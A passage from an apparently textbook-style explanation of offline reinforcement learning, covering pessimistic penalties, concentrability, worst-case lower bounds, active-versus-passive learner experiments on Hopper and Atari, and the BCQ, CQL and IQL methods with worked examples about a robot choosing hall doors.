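If the learner chooses B over A, this is 2.5 + 0 − 2 = 0.5, the true difference between the two actions. The last part is never positive for a greedy policy. The underestimate of the best action averages to zero over possible datasets, because which action is best does not depend on the data. The overestimate of the chosen action does not, because the learner chose that action partly because its estimate happened to be too high. Jin and colleagues call this dependence between the choice and the error *spurious correlation*. It is closely related to the maximisation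 bias, but with a fixed dataset the learner gets no new experience to reduce it, and actions with few records have the largest errors.

*Pessimism* counters it by subtracting a penalty that shrinks as the number of records n grows. Learners that explore often add a bonus of the same form to make rare actions attractive, and Jin and colleagues reverse its sign. The penalty is usually proportional to 1/√n because the typical error of an average shrinks at that rate. With a penalty of 2.5/√n and unrecorded actions excluded, the first example becomes:

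| Action | Estimate | Penalty | Estimate − penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| B | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 5 | excluded | excluded |

The learner now chooses A, but this does not establish that A is the best action. If B's true mean were 3, the learner would still choose A from the same data, and its expected reward would be 2 lower per decision than if it chose B. The penalty protects against the possibility that B is bad, which one record can neither confirm nor rule out. If B had two records that averaged 3, its penalised estimate would be 1.23 and the learner would choose it.

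The choice also depends on the constant in the penalty. Any constant above about 2.07 selects A, and a smaller one selects B. Rashidinejad and colleagues derive a constant from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average can stray from its mean. For K actions with rewards between 0 and 1, their penalty is

√( log(2K/δ) / (2n) )

where δ is the permitted probability that any of the estimates is off by more than its penalty. With three actions and δ = 0.05, this is 1.55/√n. Such formulas guard against the worst case and can be too cautious. *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, a 2022 paper on rules for adapting a patient's treatment over time, finds in a toy example that the results of pessimistic learning are highly sensitive to this constant.

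With a constant of zero, the learner picks the action with the highest average reward. With a very large constant, it picks the action with the most records, whatever that action earned. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that when there is only one state, no single constant is best for every dataset. Picking the most common action makes the expected loss fall exponentially as data accumulate if the best action supplies more than half of the records, but it can fail completely if the best action supplies less than half. With several states, the most common action can be wrong in some of them even when the data as a whole come mostly from good decisions, and more data will not fix this.

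### Coverage

Theorists measure coverage by comparing where a policy goes with where the data are. Let d(s,a) be the share of records with the pair (s,a). Let v^π(s,a) be the share of its time that policy π spends on that pair in the real environment, with a visit at step t weighted by γ^t. The *concentrability coefficient* of π is the largest ratio between the two:

C^π = max over (s,a) of v^π(s,a) / d(s,a)

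If the data come from π itself, C^π is 1. If π ever takes an action that the data lack, C^π is infinite.

Suppose 90% of the recorded trips in the lobby-and-hall example used the lift and the front door, and 10% used the ramp and the side door. Each trip has two steps, so the lift accounts for 45% of the records and the side door for 5%. The best policy takes the lift and then the side door, so each makes up half of its steps, ignoring discounting. The ratios are 0.5/0.45 = 1.11 for the lift and 0.5/0.05 = 10 for the side door, and the policy's coefficient is the larger of the two, 10. No recorded trip combined the lift with the side door, but this does not affect the coefficient.

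If the hall also has a back door that no one has used, any policy that uses it has an infinite coefficient. The dataset then covers the best policy but not every policy. Older guarantees for offline learning usually required *all-policy concentrability*, which is a finite bound on C^π for all policies at once. Data can meet this requirement only if they contain every action that any policy could take in any state it could reach, including actions no sensible person would try. *Single-policy concentrability* requires a finite coefficient only for the policy that the learner is meant to match. Rashidinejad and colleagues use C* for the coefficient of the optimal policy.

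A hospital's records may satisfy the weaker condition if each of the right decisions was made by some physicians, even if no single physician made all of them. The records are unlikely to satisfy the stronger condition, because physicians avoid treatments they expect to be harmful. But no one can compute C* from the log alone, because it depends on the optimal policy, which is unknown, and on the states that policy would reach.

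### The guarantee for pessimistic value iteration

*Pessimistic value iteration*, the method of Jin and colleagues, handles tasks with a fixed number of steps H and works backwards from the last. At each step h, it estimates the expected reward plus the value of the next state for every pair, subtracts a penalty Γₕ(s,a), and chooses the action with the highest result. The penalties must be large enough that, with high probability, every estimate is within its penalty of the correct target. The guarantee is then

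V*(s) − V^π̂(s) ≤ 2 × Σₕ E_π*[ Γₕ(sₕ,aₕ) ]

The left side is the loss, which is the value of the optimal policy π* minus the value of the learned policy π̂, both from starting state s. The sum on the right runs over the H steps. E_π* is the average over the states and actions that following the optimal policy would produce in the real environment, so only penalties along that path count. The factor of 2 is there because the estimate may already be too low by Γ before the learner subtracts Γ.

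In the lobby-and-hall example with random rewards, suppose the penalty is 2.5/√n and the log has 100 records of the lift and 25 of the side door. The penalties on the best path are 0.25 and 0.5, so the loss is at most 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. The bound does not depend on how many records there are of the ramp or the front door.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), an overview of the theory, proves the central step by induction. If the estimated values at the next step do not exceed the learned policy's true values, the targets computed from them are not too high either. The penalty covers the remaining estimation error, so the estimated values at the current step are not too high. Repeating the argument back to the first step shows that the learned policy earns at least as much as estimated. Its estimate is also at least as high as the estimate for the optimal path, which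 is too low by at most twice the total penalty along that path.

Without pessimism, the corresponding bound for a single decision depends on the largest penalty of any action, as *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* points out. In the example with three actions, that is at least 2.5, even without C. The pessimistic bound is only 0.16 if A is the best action, but if C is the best action, it is useless too, because the data contain no information about C.

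Jin and colleagues also prove that when rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, every algorithm's worst-case loss is at least proportional to the same kind of sum along the optimal path. Their method matches this lower bound except for factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

They allow the data collector to choose actions in any way, even adversarially. But the guarantee needs the same assumption about the recorded state as Q-learning does, so it does not cover the log of the person who looked through the glass door. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* adds that a causal reading of a log also requires *consistency*, meaning the observed outcome is the outcome of the action actually taken. A log that records a prescribed drug the patient never took would violate consistency.

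Rashidinejad and colleagues express a similar guarantee through C*. For a table with S states, rewards between 0 and 1 and N independently drawn records, the expected loss of their method is at most of the order of

√( S × C* / ((1 − γ)⁵ N) )

leaving out logarithms. The amount of data needed for a given loss grows in proportion to the number of states and to C*, so a dataset with C* = 10 must be ten times as large as one with C* = 1. Halving the loss takes four times as much data. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the required data by 100,000, although part of this increase may come from the method and not from the problem. Their lower bound contains (1 − γ)³ instead, and they expect that a more refined penalty would close the gap.

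When the data come almost entirely from an optimal policy, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so ten times as much data cuts it tenfold instead of about threefold. Behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions without using rewards, achieves the same rate on expert data. The pessimistic method achieves this rate without the user having to specify that the data came from an expert.

### Good features without enough data

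The bound for tables grows with the number of states. In supervised learning, function approximation removes this dependence if the correct answer is a weighted sum of d features and the data vary in every feature. The amount of data needed then depends on d and not on the number of possible inputs. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) proves that in offline reinforcement learning, by contrast, estimating a policy's value can require a number of records that grows exponentially with the number of steps, even if the action values of every policy are exact weighted sums of the features and the data cover all features equally.

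Their construction has H levels, each with m = d/2 ordinary states and one special state. In an ordinary state, one action leads to the special state on the next level and the other leads to an ordinary state. The data contain both actions in every ordinary state, but no special states. The features of a special state are chosen so that its value must be √m times the value of the action that leads from an ordinary state to a special one.

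At the last level, each ordinary state gives a reward of 1 or −1, with a small mean r₀, and the special state has value √m × r₀. An action in an ordinary state one level up leads to that special state, so the action also has value √m × r₀, and the special state on that upper level has √m times that value. After H levels, the special state at the top has value m^(H/2) × r₀, which is 0 if r₀ is 0 and 1 if r₀ is m^(−H/2).

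In the data, the two cases differ only in the rewards at the last level, which behave like tosses of a fair coin in one case and a very slightly biased coin in the other. Telling the coins apart takes on the order of 1/r₀² = m^H tosses. With eight features and ten levels, r₀ is 1/1,024 and the learner needs about a million records, up to a constant factor. With 20 levels it needs about a trillion. The argument extends to choosing a policy. If the agent can first choose between a certain reward of 0.5 and entering this environment, it has to know which coin it faces to choose correctly.

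The two-state example of divergence also relied on one state's value being a multiple of another's. A different algorithm could have avoided the problem in that example, but no algorithm can avoid it here, because the data don't contain the necessary information.

### Good coverage without enough data

In the construction of Wang and colleagues, the data cover every feature but omit the special states, so the concentrability coefficient is infinite for any policy that visits them. Their result therefore leaves open whether learning would be feasible if the coefficient were bounded for every policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, by Dylan Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), shows that such a bound is not enough. In their problem, all-policy concentrability holds with a coefficient of at most 16, and the learner knows that the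 correct value function is one of only two candidates. Any algorithm still needs a number of records that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. Since there can be any number of states, no fixed amount of data is enough.

The agent makes one decision that matters, a choice between two actions. One leads to a state with a known reward. The other leads to a random state from a hidden group within a very large set of intermediate states. From there, the agent moves to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step or to one that gives no reward. The data also include intermediate states outside the group, which the agent cannot reach. These lead either to the state that gives no reward or to another state, Z, whose reward the data do not show. The problem has two versions.

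| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states in the hidden group | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of moving from the group to the state that pays 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of moving from outside the group to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Better first decision | Known reward | Hidden group |

In both versions, one-eighth of the recorded moves from intermediate states lead to the state with reward 1, three-eighths lead to Z and half lead to the state with reward 0. The overall frequencies therefore do not distinguish the versions. The learner could tell them apart if it knew which states belonged to the group, but to find that out it needs several records involving the same intermediate state, and these are rare when there are far more states than records.

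The data here include states that the agent cannot reach, which Dylan Foster and colleagues call *over-coverage*. If the data contained only reachable states, the learner could find the answer from a few dozen records. Foster and colleagues also prove a version in which all the data come from policies run in the real environment, so every recorded state is reachable. The required number of records then grows either with the number of states or exponentially with the concentrability coefficient or the horizon 1/(1 − γ).

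These worst-case constructions show that any guarantee independent of the number of states needs a further assumption, though they do not show that typical datasets are this hard. One common assumption is *completeness*, which means that the learner can represent the expected targets computed from any value function it can represent. The linear environments of Jin and colleagues meet this condition, which is why their guarantee can depend on the number of features instead of the number of states. Completeness is a demanding assumption because enlarging the set of functions the learner can represent may break it. Each added function brings new targets, which may fall outside the enlarged set. A larger neural network therefore may not come closer to meeting the condition.

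Another option is to assume stronger coverage, meaning that every possible next state is well represented in the data relative to its probability of following any given state and action. Learning is then possible when the only requirement on the candidate value functions is that they include the correct one. However, this coverage assumption is hard to satisfy when each action can lead to very many different states.

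Pessimism is also harder to implement with function approximation. With a table, the learner can compute each penalty from a count. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* notes that without a table, pessimistic value iteration needs a regression method that gives a valid margin of error for each state-action pair. Alternatively, the learner can find the lowest value that the data allow for each policy, then choose the policy for which this value is highest. This search is efficient with linear functions, but it is unclear whether it is feasible in general.

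## Experiments in which one agent learns from another's data

An agent can fail to learn from the same data that another agent collected and learned from successfully. Researchers have shown this by training two agents on the same experience while letting only one choose the actions. The other agent usually performs much worse, mainly because it can't test its mistaken estimates by acting on them.

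### Extrapolation error

*Extrapolation error* is error in the estimated values of actions that appear rarely or never in the data. A neural network computes these values from weights fitted to other states and actions, so the values may be far off, and any update for those other states and actions can change them.

In the lobby-and-hall example, no one has ever used the hall's back door. Suppose its true value is 1, but the network estimates it at 10. The target for taking the lift should be 4 + 0.9 × 5 = 8.5, using the side door's value of 5. But the back door has the highest estimate, so the target becomes 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13. If an unrewarded step leads to the lift, its target becomes 11.7 instead of 7.65, so bootstrapping has spread the error to two actions that are in the log.

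An online learner would soon try the back door, receive 1, and lower its estimate of the door's value, which would also lower the targets for the earlier steps. An offline learner has no data to correct the estimate of 10, so further passes over the log only fit the earlier estimates more closely to the inflated targets. If the network had valued the back door at −3, the error would not have affected the targets, because the maximum would have been another action's value.

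The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares this with maximisation bias and adds that the overestimated action may also be missing from the dataset. More records of the side door would make the estimate for that door less noisy but provide no information about the back door.

Fujimoto and colleagues point out that the estimated value of a rare action can be badly wrong even when the log contains some examples of it. If an action makes up one record in a thousand, a large error in its value barely affects the average error that training reduces.

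### Three datasets on Hopper

Fujimoto and colleagues tested the effect on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must hop forward. Its actions are continuous motor commands, so a program can't find the maximum by comparing them all. They used DDPG, a relative of Q-learning in which a second network learns to output the action to which the value network gives the highest value. The second network can output many actions that aren't in the dataset.

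In each experiment, one DDPG agent collected a million steps of data. A second agent, with different random starting weights, learned from that data without acting in the environment.

| Dataset | How the first agent collected it | Result for the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | Its whole training run, with heavy random noise added to its actions | Performed worse than the first agent, with unstable value estimates |
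| Concurrent | Its training run with less noise, while the second agent trained alongside it from the same buffer | Performed worse in every trial, with diverging value estimates |
| Expert | Acting after its training had finished | Soon chose actions the expert would not take, and failed to learn |

The concurrent experiment is the most informative because both agents had the same data and used the same algorithm. The first agent's value estimates stayed stable. It could correct its overestimates by trying the actions it overrated, but when the second agent overrated a different action, the first agent had no reason to try it, so the data might not correct the error.

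The expert data contained the best actions but almost no examples of what happens after a bad one, so training on the data did not correct a high estimate of a bad action's value.

DDPG did learn from another policy's data on two much smaller tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm. For these tasks, 5,000 steps of purely random behaviour were enough, because random actions could reach most of the relevant states. A hopping robot that acts randomly seldom gets far enough to provide the same coverage.

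### Active and passive learners on Atari

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney turned the concurrent experiment into a general method in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They took the idea from a 1963 psychology experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who coupled pairs of young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled the movement. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

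The *active* agent plays the game, while the *passive* agent plays only when the researchers measure its score. Both are Double DQN programs with different random starting weights. They train on the same batches in the same order, drawn from the active agent's latest million steps. This removes a difference that remained in the Hopper experiment, where the agents shared a buffer but could draw different samples from it.

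The passive agent generally did much worse than the active agent across 57 Atari games. After 100 million steps of training, the two agents disagreed about the best action in more than 75% of the states in the buffer, on average. Their values were similar for the actions the active agent usually took, but less similar for other actions. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimation grew as training continued.

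Disagreement does not always lower the score, since several actions may be about equally good. In Pong, for example, many moves have no lasting consequences, and the passive agent did well. In most games, however, some of the disagreements did lower the score.

Ostrovski and colleagues then varied the experiment, mostly on Breakout, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, to find the cause. Giving the passive agent more updates on the same data made it worse, so the cause was not too little training. Switching both agents to a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network's weights) raised both scores, but the gap between them remained.

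### Why bootstrapping amplifies the problem

To test whether the passive agent failed because of its own bad targets, Ostrovski and colleagues replaced them with the active agent's targets. Both agents then received the same states, actions and targets in the same order. The passive agent stopped overestimating values relative to the active one, but its score improved only slightly, and it still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games.

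A second test removed bootstrapping altogether. The researchers trained an agent normally, then froze its policy and let it keep playing. A passive copy, which started with the same weights, learned to predict the returns that the frozen policy obtained. This is ordinary supervised learning, with no estimated values and no maximum in the target. The copy's prediction error fell as expected, but a policy that chose the actions with the highest predicted returns soon played very badly. A passive network with random initial weights also learned to predict the returns but never played better than chance.

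An agent can play badly even when its network predicts the logged data accurately. Suppose 99% of the records contain the usual action in each state, and the network predicts its value perfectly. Each of five other actions is worth 1 less, and the network's estimates for them have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The mean squared error over the records is only 0.01, but the chance that at least one of the five has a higher estimate than the usual action is 1 − 0.841⁵, or about 58%. Although training doesn't involve a maximum over actions, the agent still chooses the action with the highest estimate when it plays.

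The passive agent's network misjudges actions that are rare in the data, and choosing the action with the highest estimate is enough to turn those errors into bad play. Bootstrapping makes the problem worse by spreading the errors to common actions, so Ostrovski and colleagues call it an amplifier of the failure, not its cause. The failure therefore differs from the deadly triad, which requires bootstrapping.

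Once the agent acts on an error, it may also reach states that are rare in the data, where its estimates are even worse. An agent that makes a serious mistake in 1% of steps has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 steps without one. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) finds that offline methods often fall short because the policy performs poorly in the states it reaches in use, as well as because of errors in the learned values.

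### Exploration, replay size and frozen policies

If missing actions cause the problem, the passive agent should do better when the active agent explores more. In the experiments, the passive agent's score as a fraction of the active agent's rose when the active agent made more random moves and fell when it made fewer. Randomness in the game itself, tested with *sticky actions*, made little difference. With sticky actions, the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one, which varies what happens in the game without adding new choices to the data.

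Giving the passive agent a larger buffer also helped somewhat, but mostly delayed its decline. The active agent still learned from only the latest million steps, so its performance did not change.

In the harsher experiments, which used a frozen policy, the passive agent began as an exact copy of a good player and continued ordinary Q-learning on an unlimited supply of that player's episodes. Its performance still collapsed in all but the easiest games. Each new episode added more examples of the player's usual actions and few examples of other actions. When the researchers froze the buffer instead of the policy, performance fell more slowly, although the buffer held only a million steps. Those steps came from many successive versions of the policy, which preferred different actions.

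Replacing Q-learning with Sarsa did not prevent the collapse. The data were then on-policy, but the agent afterwards chose the actions with the highest new estimates. This produced a different policy, and the data did not cover what that policy would do.

### The network and the linear comparison

In one test, the passive agent shared the lower layers of the active agent's five-layer network and trained only the layers above them. The performance gap between the agents shrank as they shared more layers, and the passive agent matched the active agent when it trained only the last layer, which is linear. In the frozen-policy experiment, training only the last layer also greatly reduced the collapse, but training two or more layers left it almost as severe as before.

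Despite this result, linear Q-learning can diverge on a fixed dataset, as in the log with a single state. The shared layers in this experiment came from an agent that had corrected its mistakes by playing, and someone who has only a log doesn't have such layers.

On small control tasks such as CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, wider networks reduced the gap and deeper ones increased it. Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that wider networks have less need to generalise to rare actions, and that deeper ones tend towards simpler solutions that generalise too much. They did not test these explanations directly.

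In another test, the passive agent learned to copy the active agent's value estimates for all the actions in each state, including those the active agent did not take. This greatly reduced the performance gap between the two agents, closing it in some games but not others. The same network could therefore play much better when its training covered every action.

### How much of its own data a learner needs

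Ostrovski and colleagues also let the passive agent play and mixed its experience into its training batches. The gap shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the training data was the agent's own, and disappeared at 50%.

Collecting a small share of the training data itself is not always enough for a passive agent to keep up. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (Lin, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment on 55 Atari games. The passive agent played 10% of the episodes, and both agents trained on the same batches from one shared buffer, but the passive agent still lagged clearly behind. Since coverage was identical for both, the gap must have come from how the data related to each agent's policy. The same problem appears when ten agents explore separately and pool their experience, because each generates only a tenth of its own training data. In most games,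 the individual agents did worse than a single agent that collected the same total amount of data.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, extended the comparison to DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on experience simulated by that model. They used 31 tasks, mostly in simulated robotics. Passive agents again tended to do worse, whether they received the active agent's batches in the original order or had its full buffer from the start.

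In one task, the agent had to steer a point through a maze, and only the active agent reached the goal. The median location along its final route had 650 visits in the data, compared with 54.5 and 37 for the two passive agents' routes. The passive agents had therefore gone into places where their models were less reliable. Giving a passive agent an exact copy of the active agent's model throughout training did not fully close the gap, and neither had sharing the targets on Atari.

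The passive agents did even worse when trained on only the second half of the active agent's buffer, which served as expert data. Data from an agent rewarded only for exploring helped, but on hard tasks too little of it was relevant to the goal, and a mixture of exploration and task rewards worked better. Adding about 10% self-generated data restored performance to the active agent's level. A version that collected new data only when its model's predictions became unreliable needed to add less than 6% on average.

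These percentages depend on the task and the algorithm, so the 10% that was enough for DreamerV3 is not a general rule. But all three studies support the explanation that a learner's own trials concentrate on the actions whose values it currently overestimates.

### Learning from a full replay history

Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) reported much more encouraging results in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained five DQN agents on each of 60 Atari games and saved every step, about 50 million per agent. The resulting *DQN replay dataset* includes play from each agent's clumsy early games through its skilled later ones. They then trained new agents offline on this data, without restricting them to recorded actions or lowering the values of rare actions.

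The table compares these offline agents with the fully trained online DQN. A score of 100% matches the online agent, and 0% normally matches random play. QR-DQN predicts the distribution of possible returns instead of only their average. REM (Random Ensemble Mixture) trains on randomly weighted averages of 200 value estimates.

| Offline method | Median score | Games in which it beat online DQN |
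|---|---|---|
| Original DQN | 83.4% | 17 of 60 |
| DQN with the Adam optimiser | 111.9% | 41 of 60 |
| QR-DQN | 118.9% | 45 of 60 |
| REM | 123.8% | 49 of 60 |

These results show that Q-learning can work well on a fixed dataset. They don't show that passive learning is as good as active learning, because the online DQN used an older optimiser and the original algorithm. The closest comparison is in the first row, where the offline agent did better than the online DQN in only 17 games, even with five times as many updates. The other rows combine the effect of learning offline with that of a better method.

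Agarwal and colleagues also challenged the Hopper result. They repeated the final-buffer experiment on three simulated robot tasks, using both DDPG and TD3, a successor to DDPG designed to reduce overestimation. Offline DDPG did poorly again, but offline TD3 clearly outperformed the DDPG agent that had collected the data. Part of the failure on the final buffer was therefore due to DDPG. They did not repeat the concurrent or expert experiments.

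### Dataset size and diversity

Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own results mainly to the amount of data, since their own agents learned from a buffer of one million steps at a time. Agarwal and colleagues emphasise both the size and the diversity of the data. Other Atari experiments help to separate these two factors. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) provide the most useful comparison in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They trained DQN, QR-DQN and REM on data from a single, partly trained DQN agent in nine games. The other rows in the table come from Agarwal and colleagues.

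| Data for each game | Steps | Result for offline QR-DQN and REM |
|---|---|---|
| Full history of a DQN agent | 50 million | Beat the online agent in most games |
| Random tenth of that history | 5 million | Roughly matched the online agent in most of five games |
| Random hundredth | 0.5 million | Failed badly |
| First tenth of the history | 5 million | Beat the best policy in those data in most games |
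| One partly trained policy | 10 million | Mostly did worse than the policy that collected the data |

The amount of data matters, because the random 1% sample came from the same mixture of policies as the full history and was not enough. But 5 million steps from many policies worked better than 10 million from one, even though the single policy chose at random 20% of the time in four-fifths of its episodes. Those random moves show what happens after one unusual action, but the policy then goes back to its usual actions. Data from a series of changing policies also shows what happens when an agent keeps behaving differently.

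The studies used different games and settings, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of diversity. It does agree with the frozen-buffer experiment, in which the agent kept its performance longer when trained on a million steps from changing policies than on unlimited data from a single policy.

Offline methods can fail on long tasks even when the dataset is large and varied. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained several standard offline methods on up to a billion steps from simulated robot tasks. They chose data and goals so that missing coverage should not be the main obstacle. None of the methods solved all four tasks, and performance often levelled off far below the maximum. On the hardest task, moving eight cubes, every standard method failed.

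Park and colleagues used a simpler task, a combination lock, to trace part of the problem to bootstrapping. The agent must choose the correct one of two actions in each of hundreds or thousands of states, and any mistake sends it back to the start. Although the data covered all states and actions evenly, DQN with one-step targets made larger errors the further a state was from the goal. Errors were much smaller with 64-step targets, which pass through far fewer estimates. Over long sequences, then, bootstrapping can cause failure even when the data include every action, whereas in a passive Atari agent it may only amplify existing errors.

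### What the simulator results leave open

In these experiments, the agent that collected the data saw the same screen or sensor readings as the learner, so the log included everything that guided its choices. The results therefore provide no evidence about the errors that arise when a log omits such information, as happened when a person steered the delivery robot after looking through a glass door.

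Most of the data also came from learning programs that added random moves, whereas a log of human decisions may contain no examples of actions that people consider dangerous. The size of the gap on Atari does not predict how a learner would perform on such a log.

The researchers could also measure each policy by running it. Agarwal and colleagues found that their offline agents began to get worse after enough updates, and they reported the best score each agent reached during training, which they had to find by letting the agents play. A hospital could not choose among treatment policies this way without trying them on patients. The learner's value estimates are a poor substitute for such trials because they can rise while performance falls.

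## Methods for learning from fixed data and their benchmark results

Ordinary Q-learning cannot distinguish a good action that is missing from the data from one whose value its network overestimates. The main methods for fixed datasets therefore keep the learned policy close to the recorded actions, so their results again depend on the behaviour policy. These methods clearly outperform behaviour cloning on mixed and noisy data and roughly match it on expert data, but they fail on many tasks that take a thousand steps.

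### A hall with three doors

The hall in the delivery robot's building is a convenient test case. The front door is worth 2, the side door 5 and the back door 1, but the network's estimate for the back door is 10. As before, 90% of the recorded trips used the front door, 10% used the side door and none used the back door.

Ordinary Q-learning therefore values the hall at 10 and gives the lift a target of 13 instead of 8.5.

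### Batch-constrained Q-learning

A learner that stores its values in a table can limit the maximum to the actions recorded in each state. When states are camera images or sensor readings, the same state rarely appears twice, so the learner can't look up which actions the data contain for it. *Batch-constrained deep Q-learning* (BCQ), which Fujimoto and colleagues developed from their table method, trains another network to predict the behaviour policy's actions.

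In their Atari benchmark, Fujimoto and colleagues give a simple version for a finite list of actions. Let G(a|s) be the predicted probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in state s. The target is

r + γ max Q(s′,a′), over the actions a′ with G(a′|s′) > k × maxₐ G(a|s′)

where k is a threshold between 0 and 1. An action stays in the running only if it is common enough compared with the most common action in that state.

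In the hall, the side door is 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 times as common as the front door, and the back door's predicted probability is close to zero. With k = 0.05, the learner excludes only the back door, values the hall at 5 and gives the lift its correct target. With k = 0.3, it also excludes the side door and values the hall at 2. The method is Q-learning at k = 0 and imitates the most common action near k = 1.

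The threshold depends on relative frequency, so more data in the same proportions will not change the decision. With k = 0.3, the learner would still ignore the side door if the log held a million successful trips through it.

For continuous actions such as motor commands, BCQ draws several candidate actions from a generative model of the data. Another network can shift each candidate slightly, and BCQ picks the one with the highest estimated value. The method is equivalent to behaviour cloning with one candidate and no shift, and approaches Q-learning as the number of candidates and the size of the allowed shifts increase without limit.

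Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on the kinds of data on which DDPG had failed in Hopper. BCQ matched or beat the policy that collected the data in every experiment, and the only method that did better than BCQ was cloning on expert data. They also trained on 100,000 steps from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions. Cloning and DDPG did poorly on these data, while BCQ clearly outperformed the noisy expert. On Atari, BCQ learned from 10 million steps by one partly trained agent and did at least as well as that agent without its random moves. The other offline methods in the benchmark did worse.

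### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leave all actions available but change their estimated values. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) minimises the average over the data of

½ [ Q(s,a) − target ]² + α [ log Σₐ exp Q(s,a) − Σₐ b̂(a|s) Q(s,a) ]

Here b̂(a|s) is the share of records in state s that contain action a, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising it lowers the highest estimates. The last sum raises the estimates of recorded actions in proportion to how common they are.

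If a table stores the values, setting the slope of this expression to zero gives, for each recorded action,

Q(s,a) = average target − α [ p(a|s)/b̂(a|s) − 1 ]

where p is the softmax of the estimates. An estimate falls if p would choose the action more often than the data do, and rises if p would choose it less often. The back door has no target to hold its estimate in place, so the estimate falls for as long as training continues. Once it is low enough not to matter, the other two doors settle at these values:

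| Penalty strength α | Front door | Side door | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | Side door, if the back door is excluded |
| 0.1 | 2.09 | 4.21 | Side door |
| 1 | 2.34 | 1.95 | Front door |

The penalty removes the false value of 10 in either case, but any α above about 0.68 also makes the learner reject the best recorded action because it is uncommon.

The front door's estimate of 2.34 is above its true value, so CQL does not make every estimate pessimistic. Kumar and colleagues prove something weaker. If the penalty uses the policy π that the learner is evaluating, a large enough α makes the estimated value of π as a whole a lower bound on its true value. In a single state, the penalty lowers the value of π by

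α × Σ [π(a) − b̂(a)]² / b̂(a)

The penalty is zero for a policy that copies the data, 0.11α for one that always uses the front door, and 9α for one that always uses the side door. More records reduce the sampling error that the penalty has to cover, so a smaller α is enough for the guarantee.

### Implicit Q-learning

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never looks up the value of an unrecorded action during training. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, start from Sarsa, whose target uses only the recorded next action, and replace its average with an *expectile*. The value V(s) of a state minimises, over the recorded actions,

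E[ w × (Q(s,a) − V(s))² ], where w = τ if Q(s,a) is above V(s) and 1 − τ if it is below

With τ = 0.5, both weights are equal and V(s) is the ordinary average. A larger τ gives more weight to the better actions. As τ approaches 1, V(s) approaches the highest value among the recorded actions, so raising τ moves the method from Sarsa toward Q-learning.

In the hall, V satisfies τ × 0.1 × (5 − V) = (1 − τ) × 0.9 × (V − 2).

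| τ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the hall | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 4.75 |

The network's estimate for the back door may stay at 10, but no training target uses it. A τ very close to 1 makes training harder, so Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.7 for walking robots and 0.9 for mazes.

The learner then moves Q(s,a) toward r + γV(s′) by minimizing an ordinary squared error. Using the expectile here too would overvalue actions that lead to good states only by chance. If an action leads to a state worth 10 half of the time and a state worth 0 the other half, the next state is worth 5 on average, but the 0.9 expectile is 9. IQL therefore takes the expectile over actions and the average over outcomes.

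The policy is trained by weighted cloning, where each recorded action gets the weight exp(β[Q(s,a) − V(s)]), so it copies actions with higher values more strongly. In the hall example, the policy uses the side door 10% of the time with β = 0, 33% with β = 0.5 and 99.9% with β = 3.

IQL offers less protection than BCQ or CQL against an action with one lucky record. In the earlier example, action A had 1,000 records averaging 1.0, and B had a single record of 3 although its true mean was 0.5. BCQ excludes B with any threshold above 0.001, and CQL with α = 0.1 lowers its estimate to about −1.9. IQL with τ = 0.9 values the state at 1.02, close to A's average, but with β = 3 its policy would still choose B about 29% of the time. Capping the weights, as Kostrikov and colleagues do, reduces this to about 10%.

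### How the log's proportions change the answer

Suppose half of the recorded trips, rather than a tenth, had used the side door. The doors, rewards and best route would be the same, but every method except Q-learning would give the hall a different value.

| Method | Side door in 10% of records | Side door in 50% of records |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | 10 |
| BCQ, k = 0.3 | 2 | 5 |
| CQL, α = 1 | 2.34 | 4.32 |
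| IQL, τ = 0.9 | 3.5 | 4.7 |

Q-learning's answer is wrong, although it does not depend on the behaviour policy. The answers from BCQ, CQL and IQL improve when good actions are common in the data. None of these methods requires the behaviour policy's true probabilities, since BCQ estimates them and CQL and IQL reflect the recorded proportions by training on the log.

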